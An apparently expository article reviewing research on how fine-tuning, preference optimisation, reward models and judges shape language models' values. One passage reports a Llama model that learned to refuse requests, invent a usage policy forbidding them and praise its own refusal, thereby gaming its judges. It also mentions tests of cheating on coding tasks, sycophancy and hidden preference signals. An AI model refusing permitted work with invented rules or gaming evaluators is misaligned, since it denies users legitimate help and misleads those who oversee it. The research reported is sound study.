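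Those figures are for neutral answers on immigration when Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations. The change may have been even faster, because 0.09 is about the smallest drift time the researchers could have observed. They saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, and three passes through WildChat take roughly 6,000 steps.

The same base model changed differently when it was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers. Neutral answers on immigration rose by only 0.01, while supportive ones rose by 0.15. To see whether the data could explain the difference, Bhatia and colleagues searched both datasets for examples similar to their test questions and graded their stances. In WildChat, 72.3% of these examples were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. The models had therefore moved towards the stances of the examples they were trained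 on, although both datasets are normally used to teach a model to follow instructions.

### Why preference optimisation often changed little

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on two widely used preference datasets, with about 61,000 pairs from each. An AI model provided the ratings in UltraFeedback, and people provided them in HH-RLHF. The researchers report little or no drift with either dataset.

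Some of the changes they report are too large to call "minimal". On UltraFeedback, PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20. SimPO (simple preference optimisation), a relative of DPO that doesn't use the starting model as a reference, raised it by 0.27 and support for immigration by 0.18. All three changes are larger than the 0.15 by which SFT on Alpaca raised support for immigration. On abortion, no method changed any stance by more than 0.13.

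Their explanation for the small changes is a small value gap. They measure the gap for each pair as the distance between the stance probabilities of the preferred answer (s₁, n₁, o₁) and those of the rejected one (s₂, n₂, o₂), where s, n and o stand for support, neutral and oppose:

gap = √[(s₁ − s₂)² + (n₁ − n₂)² + (o₁ − o₂)²]

The gap is 0 if the two answers have the same stance probabilities, and about 1.41 if one certainly supports the topic and the other certainly opposes it. Most pairs in both datasets had a gap close to 0, and their answers differed mainly in length, tone or style. If both answers to a question about abortion are neutral, even a rater with strong views can only choose between them on qualities such as clarity.

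If a model's values drift little during preference optimisation, the raters or the judge may still have had particular values that the candidate answers gave them no chance to express. The effect of the gaps between paired answers also depends on their direction as well as their size. If half of the pairs reward support for a position and half reward opposition, the gaps may be large and the net effect small. A dataset in which most gaps are tiny can still move a model if the few large ones all favour the same side.

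### A test with opposing answers

To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues made a dataset with a large value gap. They took 9,453 prompts from the two preference datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each, one supporting the value in question and one opposing it. In one condition they labelled the supporting answer as preferred, and in the other they labelled the opposing answer as preferred. The two conditions form a swap experiment, because only the labels differ.

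The table shows the change in the preferred stance for Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat. In each cell, the first figure is for training that favored support and the second is for training that favored opposition.

| | Immigration | Abortion | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 / +0.08 | −0.01 / +0.01 | +0.05 / +0.04 |
| DPO | +0.53 / +0.46 | +0.84 / +0.90 | +0.44 / +0.57 |
| SimPO | +0.15 / +0.02 | +0.43 / 0.00 | +0.24 / +0.02 |

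DPO changed the model's stance on abortion by more than SFT on WildChat had changed its stance on immigration. Preference optimisation can therefore override what SFT taught, and the small drift with the standard datasets is due more to those datasets than to this stage of training. On immigration, the share of supportive answers after DPO was 0.59 higher when supportive answers were labelled as preferred than when opposing answers were. The difference was 0.21 with SimPO and 0.02 with PPO.

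The results were less clear for racism. Measured support for racism rose by 0.18 when DPO training favored answers that oppose it, and fell by 0.07 when training favored answers that support it. The grader received only the topic name "racism", and it may have counted some answers about fighting racism as support for the topic.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies a stance the SFT model already favours but only partly instils one the model does not favour. Their full results are less uniform. For Qwen3 4B, DPO moved the preferred stance further towards support than towards opposition on 9 of the 11 topics. For Llama 3 3B, it moved further towards opposition on 6 of the 11, and on abortion opposition became the dominant answer. SimPO's results for Llama fit the conclusion better than DPO's, because SimPO moved the model almost only towards support on the three topics in the table.

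They attribute the partial shift to a stronger training signal for answers that the SFT model is already likely to give. But at the first step of DPO, the loss gives every pair the same weight, regardless of how likely its answers are. The log-odds formula offers a simpler explanation. An increase of 3 in the log-odds takes a stance from 40% of answers to 93%, but from 5% to only 51%. These starting points are invented, but the resulting increases of 0.53 and 0.46 match DPO's two figures for immigration. Training could therefore change the log-odds equally in both directions and still change the share of answers unequally.

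Different learning rates also weaken the comparison between methods. Bhatia and colleagues used the settings recommended for each method, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, so some of DPO's larger effect may come from its larger updates. They attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, but DPO has one built in too.

After SFT on Alpaca instead of WildChat, PPO with opposing responses labelled as preferred raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54. It moved the model further towards opposition than DPO did on 8 of the 11 topics. The paper reports identical magnitudes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen3 4B in this test, so at least one of the two sets must be wrong. If either set is right, the effect of PPO depends heavily on the SFT data that came before it, an interaction of the kind described in the previous section.

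### The direction of β

Bhatia and colleagues also varied the penalty weight β. They report that a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point in PPO, as the KL-penalised formula implies. For DPO, however, they state that a smaller β keeps the model closer.

This contradicts the standard convention. The β in DPO is the same penalty weight as in that formula, so a smaller value lets the model move further. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) follows the convention and reports the reciprocal of its DPO coefficient, so a larger number means stronger pressure from the preference data. Bhatia and colleagues write that their runs confirmed their statement. A short run can behave that way because the first updates in DPO are proportional to β, but the effect comes from stopping early. A developer who lowered β to protect the values learned in SFT would weaken the penalty.

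### Gemini with and without the later stages

In an informal 2026 post, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared training stages in much larger models. The team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT, using Gemini's own mixture of training data. It then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through other stages such as reinforcement learning.

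The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- choices in single-prompt dilemmas about alignment, and whether the model recognised that it was in a test;
- refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, and unsafe answers to harmful ones;
- cheating on a programming task in which the model had to speed up an algorithm;
- responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from users.

The SFT-only and production models scored very similarly. This surprised the team, which concluded that the combination of pretraining and SFT causes most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. The team was cautious about extending this claim to other model families, and noted that the result may change in future versions of Gemini.

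The finding agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' results for the standard preference datasets, but the tests measure how safely a model behaves, and equally safe models can have different views on immigration. The comparison also doesn't separate the influence of pretraining from that of SFT, or rule out an indirect influence from reinforcement learning. If earlier models that had gone through reinforcement learning wrote some of the SFT answers, its effects would be present in the SFT-only models too.

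Averages can also hide changes. Huang and Cai distinguish how much a model gives way to users from which questions it gives way on. In most of the training histories they studied, sycophancy was present before tuning, and its average level typically changed by about 0.11 between the base model and the released one. Tuning mostly determined which questions the released model gave way on, and preference optimisation played a large part. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, using the checkpoint after preference optimisation to predict those questions removed 85% of the remaining error. Using a model with the same base but different tuning removed only 19%. Value profiles that average 50 questions per topic could conceal similar changes.

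### What base models already contain

Researchers can also look inside a model instead of asking it questions. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* for seven base models and the tuned version of each. They started from moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgments rest on distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

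The method has three steps:

1. The researchers gave each model about 200 short scenarios per foundation and recorded its internal activations, the numbers that it computes while it processes text.
2. They subtracted the average activation for other scenarios from the average for one foundation. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that stands for, say, care.
3. They fed the model posts from Reddit that people had labelled by foundation, and measured how far the labelled posts lay from comparison text along that direction.

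The base models separated all five foundations in all seven cases, with standardised distances from 0.16 to 0.71, though separation at the lower end was not far above chance. The effect of tuning depended on the model family. The distance for care grew by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B and the distance for sanctity grew by 0.25 in Mistral 7B, while Qwen2.5 7B became worse at separating all five foundations. Yu and colleagues describe tuning as selectively rewiring a moral structure that pretraining had already produced.

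A model can distinguish care from authority without putting care first. A base model needs the distinction to predict text by people with all kinds of moral views. The researchers so tested whether the directions also affect behaviour, by adding them to the activations while the model answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted in proportion to the amount added. Adding the same relative amount had about three and a half times as much effect on the tuned Llama 3.1 8B as on its base version, but in the Qwen models tuning reduced the effect by a factor of two to four. Pretraining thus supplied directions that can influence moral answers, and tuning changed how strongly they do so.

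Sycophancy is a clearer example of a tendency that appears in a base model's answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures how often a model sides with the user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The base versions of SmolLM3 3B, Tülu 3 8B and Olmo 3 7B did so 71% to 72% of the time. SFT raised the figure to 92% for SmolLM3 and 80% for Olmo 3, and DPO then added only two points for Olmo 3.

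The base models' tendency does not come entirely from human text. Huang and Cai found that sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B jumped when midtraining introduced instruction data, before the stage its developers call SFT. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, sycophancy stayed low until SFT, and in K2-Horizon it was present from the first pretraining checkpoint they measured. The boundary between a base model and a tuned one falls at different points in different developers' processes.

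### From the date of a change to its source

Bhatia and colleagues found that neutrality on immigration rose during SFT on WildChat. GPT-3.5 wrote the neutral answers in that dataset, in conversation with users. Of 500 neutral examples the researchers examined, 62% were refusals, which they trace to GPT-3.5, and 38% were balanced discussions. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote Alpaca's answers. The new profile comes most directly from the example answers, which were themselves shaped by the training data, raters and developers of another company's model.

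Besides having different answers, WildChat uses real users' prompts and has more than five times as many training examples as Alpaca. To attribute the difference in values to the models that wrote the answers, one would have to give both models the same prompts and train separately on each set of answers.

The order of the stages also affects the comparison. If the example answers and the raters could each make a model neutral on their own, the whole change appears during SFT, because it comes first, and the raters seem to have contributed nothing.

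The experiments in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) can expose such effects. They start with three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, after SFT on data that favour Republican positions, Democratic positions or an even mixture. On a scale from 0 (fully Republican) to 1 (fully Democratic), these versions scored 0.00, 0.98 and 0.51. They then undergo further SFT, DPO or GRPO, or DPO and GRPO in either order, with varying mixtures of partisan data. This produces 297 more checkpoints, so one can compare how the same stage affects models with different training histories.

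Comparing stages can also miss a disposition that pretraining supplied and tuning only brought out. Suppose a base model was trained on far more text in favour of immigration than against it, but responds to direct questions with rambling text that a grader marks as neutral. SFT on cooking recipes and programming questions teaches it to answer directly, and its answers now support immigration. The profile changed during SFT, although the SFT data contained nothing about immigration.

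Bhatia and colleagues checked the stances in the tuning data and found that the models moved in the direction of the examples, which makes this less likely in their case. The check does not show how much of the movement depended on what the models had learned before tuning, and they deliberately left the influence of pretraining to future work. Measuring that influence requires giving the same tuning data to base models that learned from different text.

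## Changing the pretrained model while keeping the feedback fixed

Researchers can measure what the starting model contributes with a swap experiment, training two or more starting models on the same comparisons with the same settings. Any difference between the trained models that is larger than chance must then come from the starting models, including how they respond to the feedback.

Such an experiment does not show which property of the starting model matters. Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemma models learned from different text, but they also differ in size, architecture and tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens). Pretraining the same architecture on different collections of text would isolate the effect of the text, but *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) dismisses that experiment as costly and unrealistic. Most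 of the evidence therefore comes from models that companies had already released.

### Scoring one-word answers

The most detailed study of this kind is *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), by Brian Christian and colleagues. The researchers give a reward model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, which produces a complete ranking of one-token answers. In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

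Christian and colleagues measured such differences systematically with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family"). They used ten leading public reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3, to score nouns from this list as responses to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

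When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. A model that simply gave high scores to familiar words would rank them highly in both cases, so the reversal is good evidence that the scores reflect what the words mean.

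The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the ranks in both groups followed a bell curve, a random rank from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The Llama-based models also favored agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. On average, the Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring tokens included 2.3 agency words and 3.7 communion words, compared with no agency words and five communion words for the Gemma-based models.

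A second list covers the five moral foundations. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher under both prompts, so these differences may have little to do with values.

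Several developers built the public models with different data and methods, so comparing them is not a swap experiment. Size could also explain the differences between the models. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while all the Llama-based ones have 3 or 8 billion.

### Looking for the difference in the underlying models

If the reward models inherited the difference, it should also appear in the language models they were built from. Christian and colleagues measured the log-probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. The instruction-tuned versions, which Google and Meta had already trained as assistants, showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal, and so did the pretrained versions.

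They also described the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. Solving the KL-penalised formula for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β × log [P₂(y | x) / P₁(y | x)] + c(x)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of answer y under the two models. The term c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it does not affect the ranking of answers. If P₁ comes from Gemma and P₂ from Llama, r is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama under ideal training. Nobody trained Llama this way, but the formula helps find the answers on which the two models differ most.

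The raw ratio gives too much weight to rare tokens. If one model assigns a token a probability of one in a million and the other one in a trillion, the log-ratio is 13.8, though neither model would ever produce the token in practice. The researchers therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½ (P₁ + P₂) × log (P₂ / P₁)

The rare token now scores about 0.000007, while a token that goes from 10% to 50% scores 0.48. To test the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "tradition", and compared it with the original. Those ten words had the ten highest scores.

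For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of the 85,517 tokens that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B share. "Love" ranked above only a formatting mark. Christian and colleagues then paired each of three Gemma 2 models with each of seven Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap generally grew with model size. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the contrast between the families, although this test used only one prompt and only instruction-tuned models.

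### How much feedback it takes to change the preference

For the swap experiment, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models in pairs, one from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and one from Gemma 2 2B IT (instruction-tuned). They used the same comparisons and settings for both models in a pair. They trained one pair on all of the roughly 77,000 comparisons in the Skywork dataset, and other pairs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback dataset.

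In the Skywork pair, the gap in how the two models ranked agency and communion words was widest at the start of training, narrowed over roughly the first third, and then stayed about the same. The remaining gap depended little on the choice of dataset but was smaller with more data. Roughly 100,000 comparisons or more appeared necessary to counteract the difference between Llama and Gemma.

That figure does not apply to other starting models. A reward model built from Qwen2.5 3B Instruct favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the others remained after more than 100,000 comparisons. On the Skywork data, its preference for communion did not weaken during training.

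The researchers also examined a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model from another team. The two still differed strikingly after each was trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. But that team's method includes a term that preserves the starting model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve the model's preferences. The result therefore does not show that such differences would remain after ordinary training on 630,000 comparisons.

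The number of comparisons needed probably also depends on their subject. Most comparisons in general-purpose datasets have little to do with freedom or love. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, DPO almost completely changed a chat model's stance on abortion using fewer than 10,000 pairs of opposing answers. A dataset that directly compared agency with communion might therefore close the gap with fewer pairs.

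Two features of the training limit how precisely we can interpret these figures. Christian and colleagues trained one model per condition, so they could not estimate how much the gap varies between runs. They also used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model and may leave more of the original preferences in place. The experiment shows that the starting model affects the reward models' scores, but they did not use the reward models to train chat models, so we don't know how far those scores would move a chat model's value profile.

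### What instruction-tuned starting models leave open

These differences are hard to attribute to pretraining, mainly because all the trained reward models started from instruction-tuned models. Replacing Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with Gemma 2 2B IT changes the pretraining but also replaces Meta's example answers and preference data with Google's. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of all the training a model had received before the new comparisons.

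The check on the pretrained versions partly answers this objection. They already differed in the same direction, so the later tuning cannot be the only cause. The check doesn't show how much the tuning added, or whether a reward model built directly from a pretrained version would keep the difference for as long. Even a pretrained version may have learned from some assistant-style text.

Itzhak and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from pretrained models, although they study cognitive biases instead of values. One such bias is the framing effect, where a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each separately on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds. They then scored every resulting model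 on 32 biases and used the scores to test whether models with the same pretraining were more alike than models with the same instruction data.

They measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 if a grouping explains nothing. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. The models' biases therefore matched their pretraining more closely than their instruction data, but a score of 0.104 still means the groups overlapped heavily. The instruction data also made more difference to OLMo than to T5, so the two sources interacted.

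OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, so the result can't be attributed to the text alone. It does make it less likely that earlier tuning always explains persistent differences between starting models. Testing whether the same holds for agency and communion, or for immigration, would require a similar experiment with a value profile as the outcome.

### Comparing the starting model with the feedback data

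In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the feedback as well as the starting model. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using either DPO or PPO, for eight combinations. Each run began with SFT on the dataset's preferred answers.

They studied the trade-off between honesty and kindness. In one scenario, a baker asks an expert how a cake tasted, and the expert privately gives it between one and five stars. The model has to choose what the expert would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". To interpret the choices, the researchers used a model of polite speech from cognitive science, in which the probability of a remark u rises with its total usefulness:

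P(u) ∝ exp(α × [w_inf × U_inf(u) + w_soc × U_soc(u) + w_pre × U_pre(u)])

U_inf measures how well the listener can infer the true rating, and U_soc measures how favourable a rating the listener will infer. U_pre measures how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be known for. The researchers used each model's choices to estimate the three weights, that balance, and α, which reflects how consistently the model picks the most useful remark.

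With both datasets and both methods, Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did, and less on how the speaker comes across. UltraFeedback led to more weight on information, and HH-RLHF to more weight on kindness. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. The two starting models generally did not converge, except that under PPO all four combinations of model and dataset ended with a similar balance between honesty and kindness. Under DPO, Qwen moved almost entirely to the honest side while Llama stayed more mixed.

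Murthy and colleagues conclude that the choice of base model and pretraining data may matter more than the feedback dataset or the tuning method. Their experiment is stronger evidence about the starting model than about pretraining, because both models were again instruction-tuned. The result also depends on the alternatives they compared. Bhatia and colleagues found that most answer pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF have a value gap close to zero, so swapping one dataset for the other changes the feedback only mildly on many topics. Feedback designed to reward blunt answers could have had a much larger effect.

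The PPO runs are a particularly weak test of the feedback's effect. They all used the same reward model, ArmoRM, so changing the dataset changed the SFT answers but not the model that scored them. ArmoRM's training data also included parts of both datasets. ArmoRM is one of the ten public reward models that Christian and colleagues examined, and its developers built it from Llama 3, so the scoring was not independent of the starting models in the comparison.

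### Changing only the text

Another approach is to continue pretraining copies of one partly or fully pretrained model on different texts, so that the architecture, the tokeniser and all earlier training stay the same. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. It continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text, each from news sites and from Reddit.

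"From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks" used the Political Compass Test to measure how further pretraining on partisan text changed models' political leanings. The test scores answers on a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10. RoBERTa can only fill in blanks, so its answers were determined by comparing the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose" in the sentence "I … with this statement". Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. In the largest shift the paper highlights, left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03.

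Most of the other shifts were small. For RoBERTa, Reddit text changed the social score by 1.60 points on average and news text by 0.64. Feng and colleagues suggest that the new collections may have been too small, or the extra training too short, to change the original lean much. Political text can change a model's answers, but the experiment did not measure how much of an ordinary model's lean comes from such text. The models were also not trained as assistants afterwards, so it is unclear whether the shifts would have lasted through that training.

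Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, add the later stages. They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and made six copies. Each copy trained on another 500 million tokens from a single source:

- ordinary web text, or web text with a different filter;
- discussions of norms and of how AI models should behave;
- safety text, which contains harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them;
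- mathematical web pages;
- synthetic educational text.

All six copies then went through the same SFT and the same DPO on UltraFeedback. The researchers measured how often each model refused harmful requests, a behavior SFT had taught all six. They define erosion as the refusal rate after SFT minus the rate after DPO.

After SFT, the copy trained on web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the copy trained on safety text refused 88.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. During DPO, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points for the web-text copy and 24.0 for the safety-text copy. The difference is still clear when these averages are converted to log-odds, which fell by 1.85 and 1.43, so the choice of scale does not explain it. When the researchers replaced DPO with GRPO on an arithmetic task, the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points for the web-text copy and 6.1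 for the safety-text copy, although both learned the task equally well.

The safety text made almost no difference to refusal before preference optimisation, so a developer who tested the two models after SFT would have considered them equivalent. The text affected how much of the SFT training survived preference optimisation.

The safety text also gave more protection when it came last. In another experiment, two copies of the model were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell 2.6 points during DPO for the copy trained on the safety text last, and 12.7 points for the copy trained on it first. The type of text mattered too. Discussions of norms gave no consistent protection, but the copy trained on educational text ended with a refusal rate not significantly different from the safety copy's.

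The amount of safety text needed depends on how much training came before it. When 500 million tokens of safety text amounted to 1% of the earlier training, they reduced erosion by about 9 points. At 0.1% the reduction was 3 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across runs, and at 0.0125% it was about half a point. Commercial-scale training can easily exceed the smallest of these fractions. For example, Olmo 3's midtraining is about 1.7% as large as the pretraining before it. But Lu and colleagues tested only models with 1 billion parameters, so the same thresholds may not apply to larger models.

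They did not find a broad change in values. In their tests of sycophancy, the ranking of the six copies depended on the scoring method, and tests of other values and personality traits showed no consistent direction. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, which suggests a general tendency to refuse. The experiment is still useful for attribution because it isolates the text well, and it shows that late pretraining can affect how a model responds to feedback without visibly changing its behaviour before the feedback.

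### Resemblance to a corpus is not an effect of it

Researchers can leave the training text unchanged, measure its political content and compare that with what the finished model writes. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families with open and largely separate training data. They took large random samples of documents and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

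| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3 SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3 DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

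Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The tuning data contained less political text than the pretraining data, but its political text leaned further left.

Ceron and colleagues then calculated each dataset's stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. The stance is (S − O) / (S + O), where S and O are the numbers of documents that support and oppose the policy. They measured the models' stances using 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, with 2,160 answers per statement. Across the eight issues, the stances of models and their training data had an average correlation of 0.88. The correlation was 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model and Dolma 3. For Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because many of its answers were invalid.

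A correlation of 0.88 sounds like strong evidence that the models learned their stances from these datasets. But the pretraining datasets also correlate with one another, at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates with its own corpus at r₁, and that corpus correlates with another at r₂, the model's correlation with the other corpus must be at least:

r₁ × r₂ − √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

With r₁ = 0.88 and r₂ = 0.96, this gives 0.71. The arithmetic alone therefore nearly guarantees that a model would resemble a corpus it had never seen. The high correlation is consistent with pretraining text influencing political stances, but it can't show which corpus did so.

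The correlation between models' stances and those in their training data also does not separate the influence of pretraining from that of tuning. It rose only slightly during tuning, from 0.91 between the base model and its midtraining data to 0.96 between the SFT model and the SFT data. Ceron and colleagues take this to suggest that pretraining had already established the match. However, all the datasets lean in the same direction on all eight issues, so the SFT data might have produced a similar pattern in a neutral base model. The correlation also ignores overall strength, so it would be 1 even if a model's stance on every issue were exactly twice as strong as its corpus's. The researchers describe the link as associative and say it does not show that changing the data would change the models proportionally.

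In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) compare models' views on 32 US Supreme Court cases with the views of survey respondents and those expressed in documents. The cases cover topics such as abortion and voting rights. An earlier survey had asked at least 1,500 people per case whether they agreed with the Court, and the researchers put the same questions to eight tuned models. For each case, they also searched five large text collections for relevant documents and had Llama 3 70B rate how much each document supported the Court's decision.

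Two versions of OLMo correlated with Dolma, their actual pretraining corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. Most models did not correlate significantly with the survey respondents. Xu and colleagues also used the Williams test to check whether the difference between a model's correlations with two groups or corpora could be due to chance. Both OLMo models were significantly closer to Dolma than to the human groups. Llama 3 70B was not clearly closer to its corpus (0.53) than to Democratic respondents (0.48).

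Only the OLMo models had trained on exactly the corpus they were compared with. For the other models, the researchers had to use similar public collections or did not know the training data at all. GPT-4o's training data is unknown, yet it too was significantly closer to Dolma and two other corpora than to the survey respondents. OpenAI may have trained it on some of the same web pages, but this is another case of a model resembling a corpus it is not known to have learned from. Llama 3 70B both answered the questions and rated the documents, so any bias in how it read the documents could make its answers and its corpus look more alike than they are.

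The weak match with survey respondents is not evidence against an influence from human raters either, because the respondents were a sample of the American public who had never rated the models' answers. A developer's raters could hold quite different views, and their instructions could lead them to reward something other than their own opinions.

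## Changing the judge while keeping the data fixed

A swap experiment can also measure what a judge contributes. The cleanest version has four steps:

1. Choose one starting model and one set of prompts, and generate all the candidate answers before any judge sees them.
2. Give every judge the same answers and the same rubric (the instructions on what to reward), and store each judge's labels.
3. Train one model per judge with identical settings, and repeat this with several random seeds, using the same seeds for each judge.
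4. Measure the value profiles of the trained models with a grader that is none of the judges.

If the judges rated different answers, a difference between the trained models could come from the answers. If the judges had different rubrics, it could come from the developer's instructions.

The grader has to be independent because training teaches a model whatever its judge rewards, including the judge's mistakes. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same prompts under different judges. They measured the results with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that had also supplied the labels for training the judges. Under a judge that reasons before it scores, a Llama model learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add that the refusal was appropriate. gpt-oss-120b gave such answers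 high scores. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, but on a creative writing benchmark it preferred the Llama model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. An independent grader can therefore be fooled too. A grader that classifies political stances might count invented refusals as neutral answers, so researchers should also read a sample of the answers themselves.

### What a swap cancels, and two controls

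The KL-penalised formula shows what the comparison measures in the ideal case. Let d_A be the difference between judge A's scores for two answers to the same prompt, and d_B the same difference for judge B. Two models that start from the same point and train under the two judges then differ by:

log-odds under A − log-odds under B = (d_A − d_B) / β

The starting model's log-odds cancel, as intended, but so does anything the two judges have in common. Suppose judge A scores a supportive answer on immigration 1.0 higher than a neutral one, judge B scores it 0.8 higher, and β = 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of a supportive answer over a neutral one by 7.4 under judge A and by 5.0 under judge B. Training under either judge makes the model much more supportive, but switching judges changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

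A run with a neutral judge, which has no preference on the topic, reveals the common part. In the example, this judge would leave the odds unchanged, so comparing it with A would show the full factor of 7.4. In practice, the neutral run also shows how much training changes the model for reasons unrelated to the topic.

The second control is to reverse the labels. The researcher takes judge A's labels, swaps "preferred" and "rejected" in every pair, and trains another model. Unlike a neutral judge, this control keeps every pair of answers the same. Suppose training shifts a preference by c regardless of which answers are labeled "preferred", and judge A's labels shift it by a further s, or by −s when reversed. The total shift is then c + s with the normal labels and c − s with the reversed ones. The average of the two shifts is c, and the difference between them is 2s, which is twice what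 the judge added.

Online methods such as PPO and GRPO do not keep the data fixed. The model writes new answers as it learns, so after the first update the two judges score different answers. The comparison still gives the judge's total effect, because the researcher changed nothing else, but that total now includes indirect effects through the answers the model writes. For example, a judge that rewards brevity could lead a model to stop giving opinions, and the judge would then have no opinions to score. Training with DPO on a stored set of answers avoids this, but the model then learns from answers it may no longer give.

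### A preference hidden in number sequences

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, used stored answers and both controls to test whether a judge can pass on a preference through answers unrelated to it. The preference was for an animal, and the answers were lists of numbers.

The starting model was Qwen 2.5 7B. It received prompts that asked it to continue a short series such as 796, 689, 494, and wrote five continuations of each. The judge was a second copy of the same model, with a system prompt telling it that it loved cats (or lions, or pandas) and thought about them all the time. The researchers did not ask the judge for a verdict. They calculated how much more probable each list was under this prompt than under a neutral one:

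score = log P(list | judge told that it loves cats) − log P(list | neutral judge)

For each prompt, the highest-scoring list became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring list became the rejected one. The researchers trained the starting model on up to 10,000 preferred lists with SFT, on up to 30,000 pairs with DPO, or with SFT followed by DPO. They then asked it to name its favourite animal out of five, using 50 wordings of the question.

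The table shows the change in the model's preference for the judge's animal, relative to a model trained under a neutral judge. In each cell, the first figure is for normal labels and the second for reversed labels.

| | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
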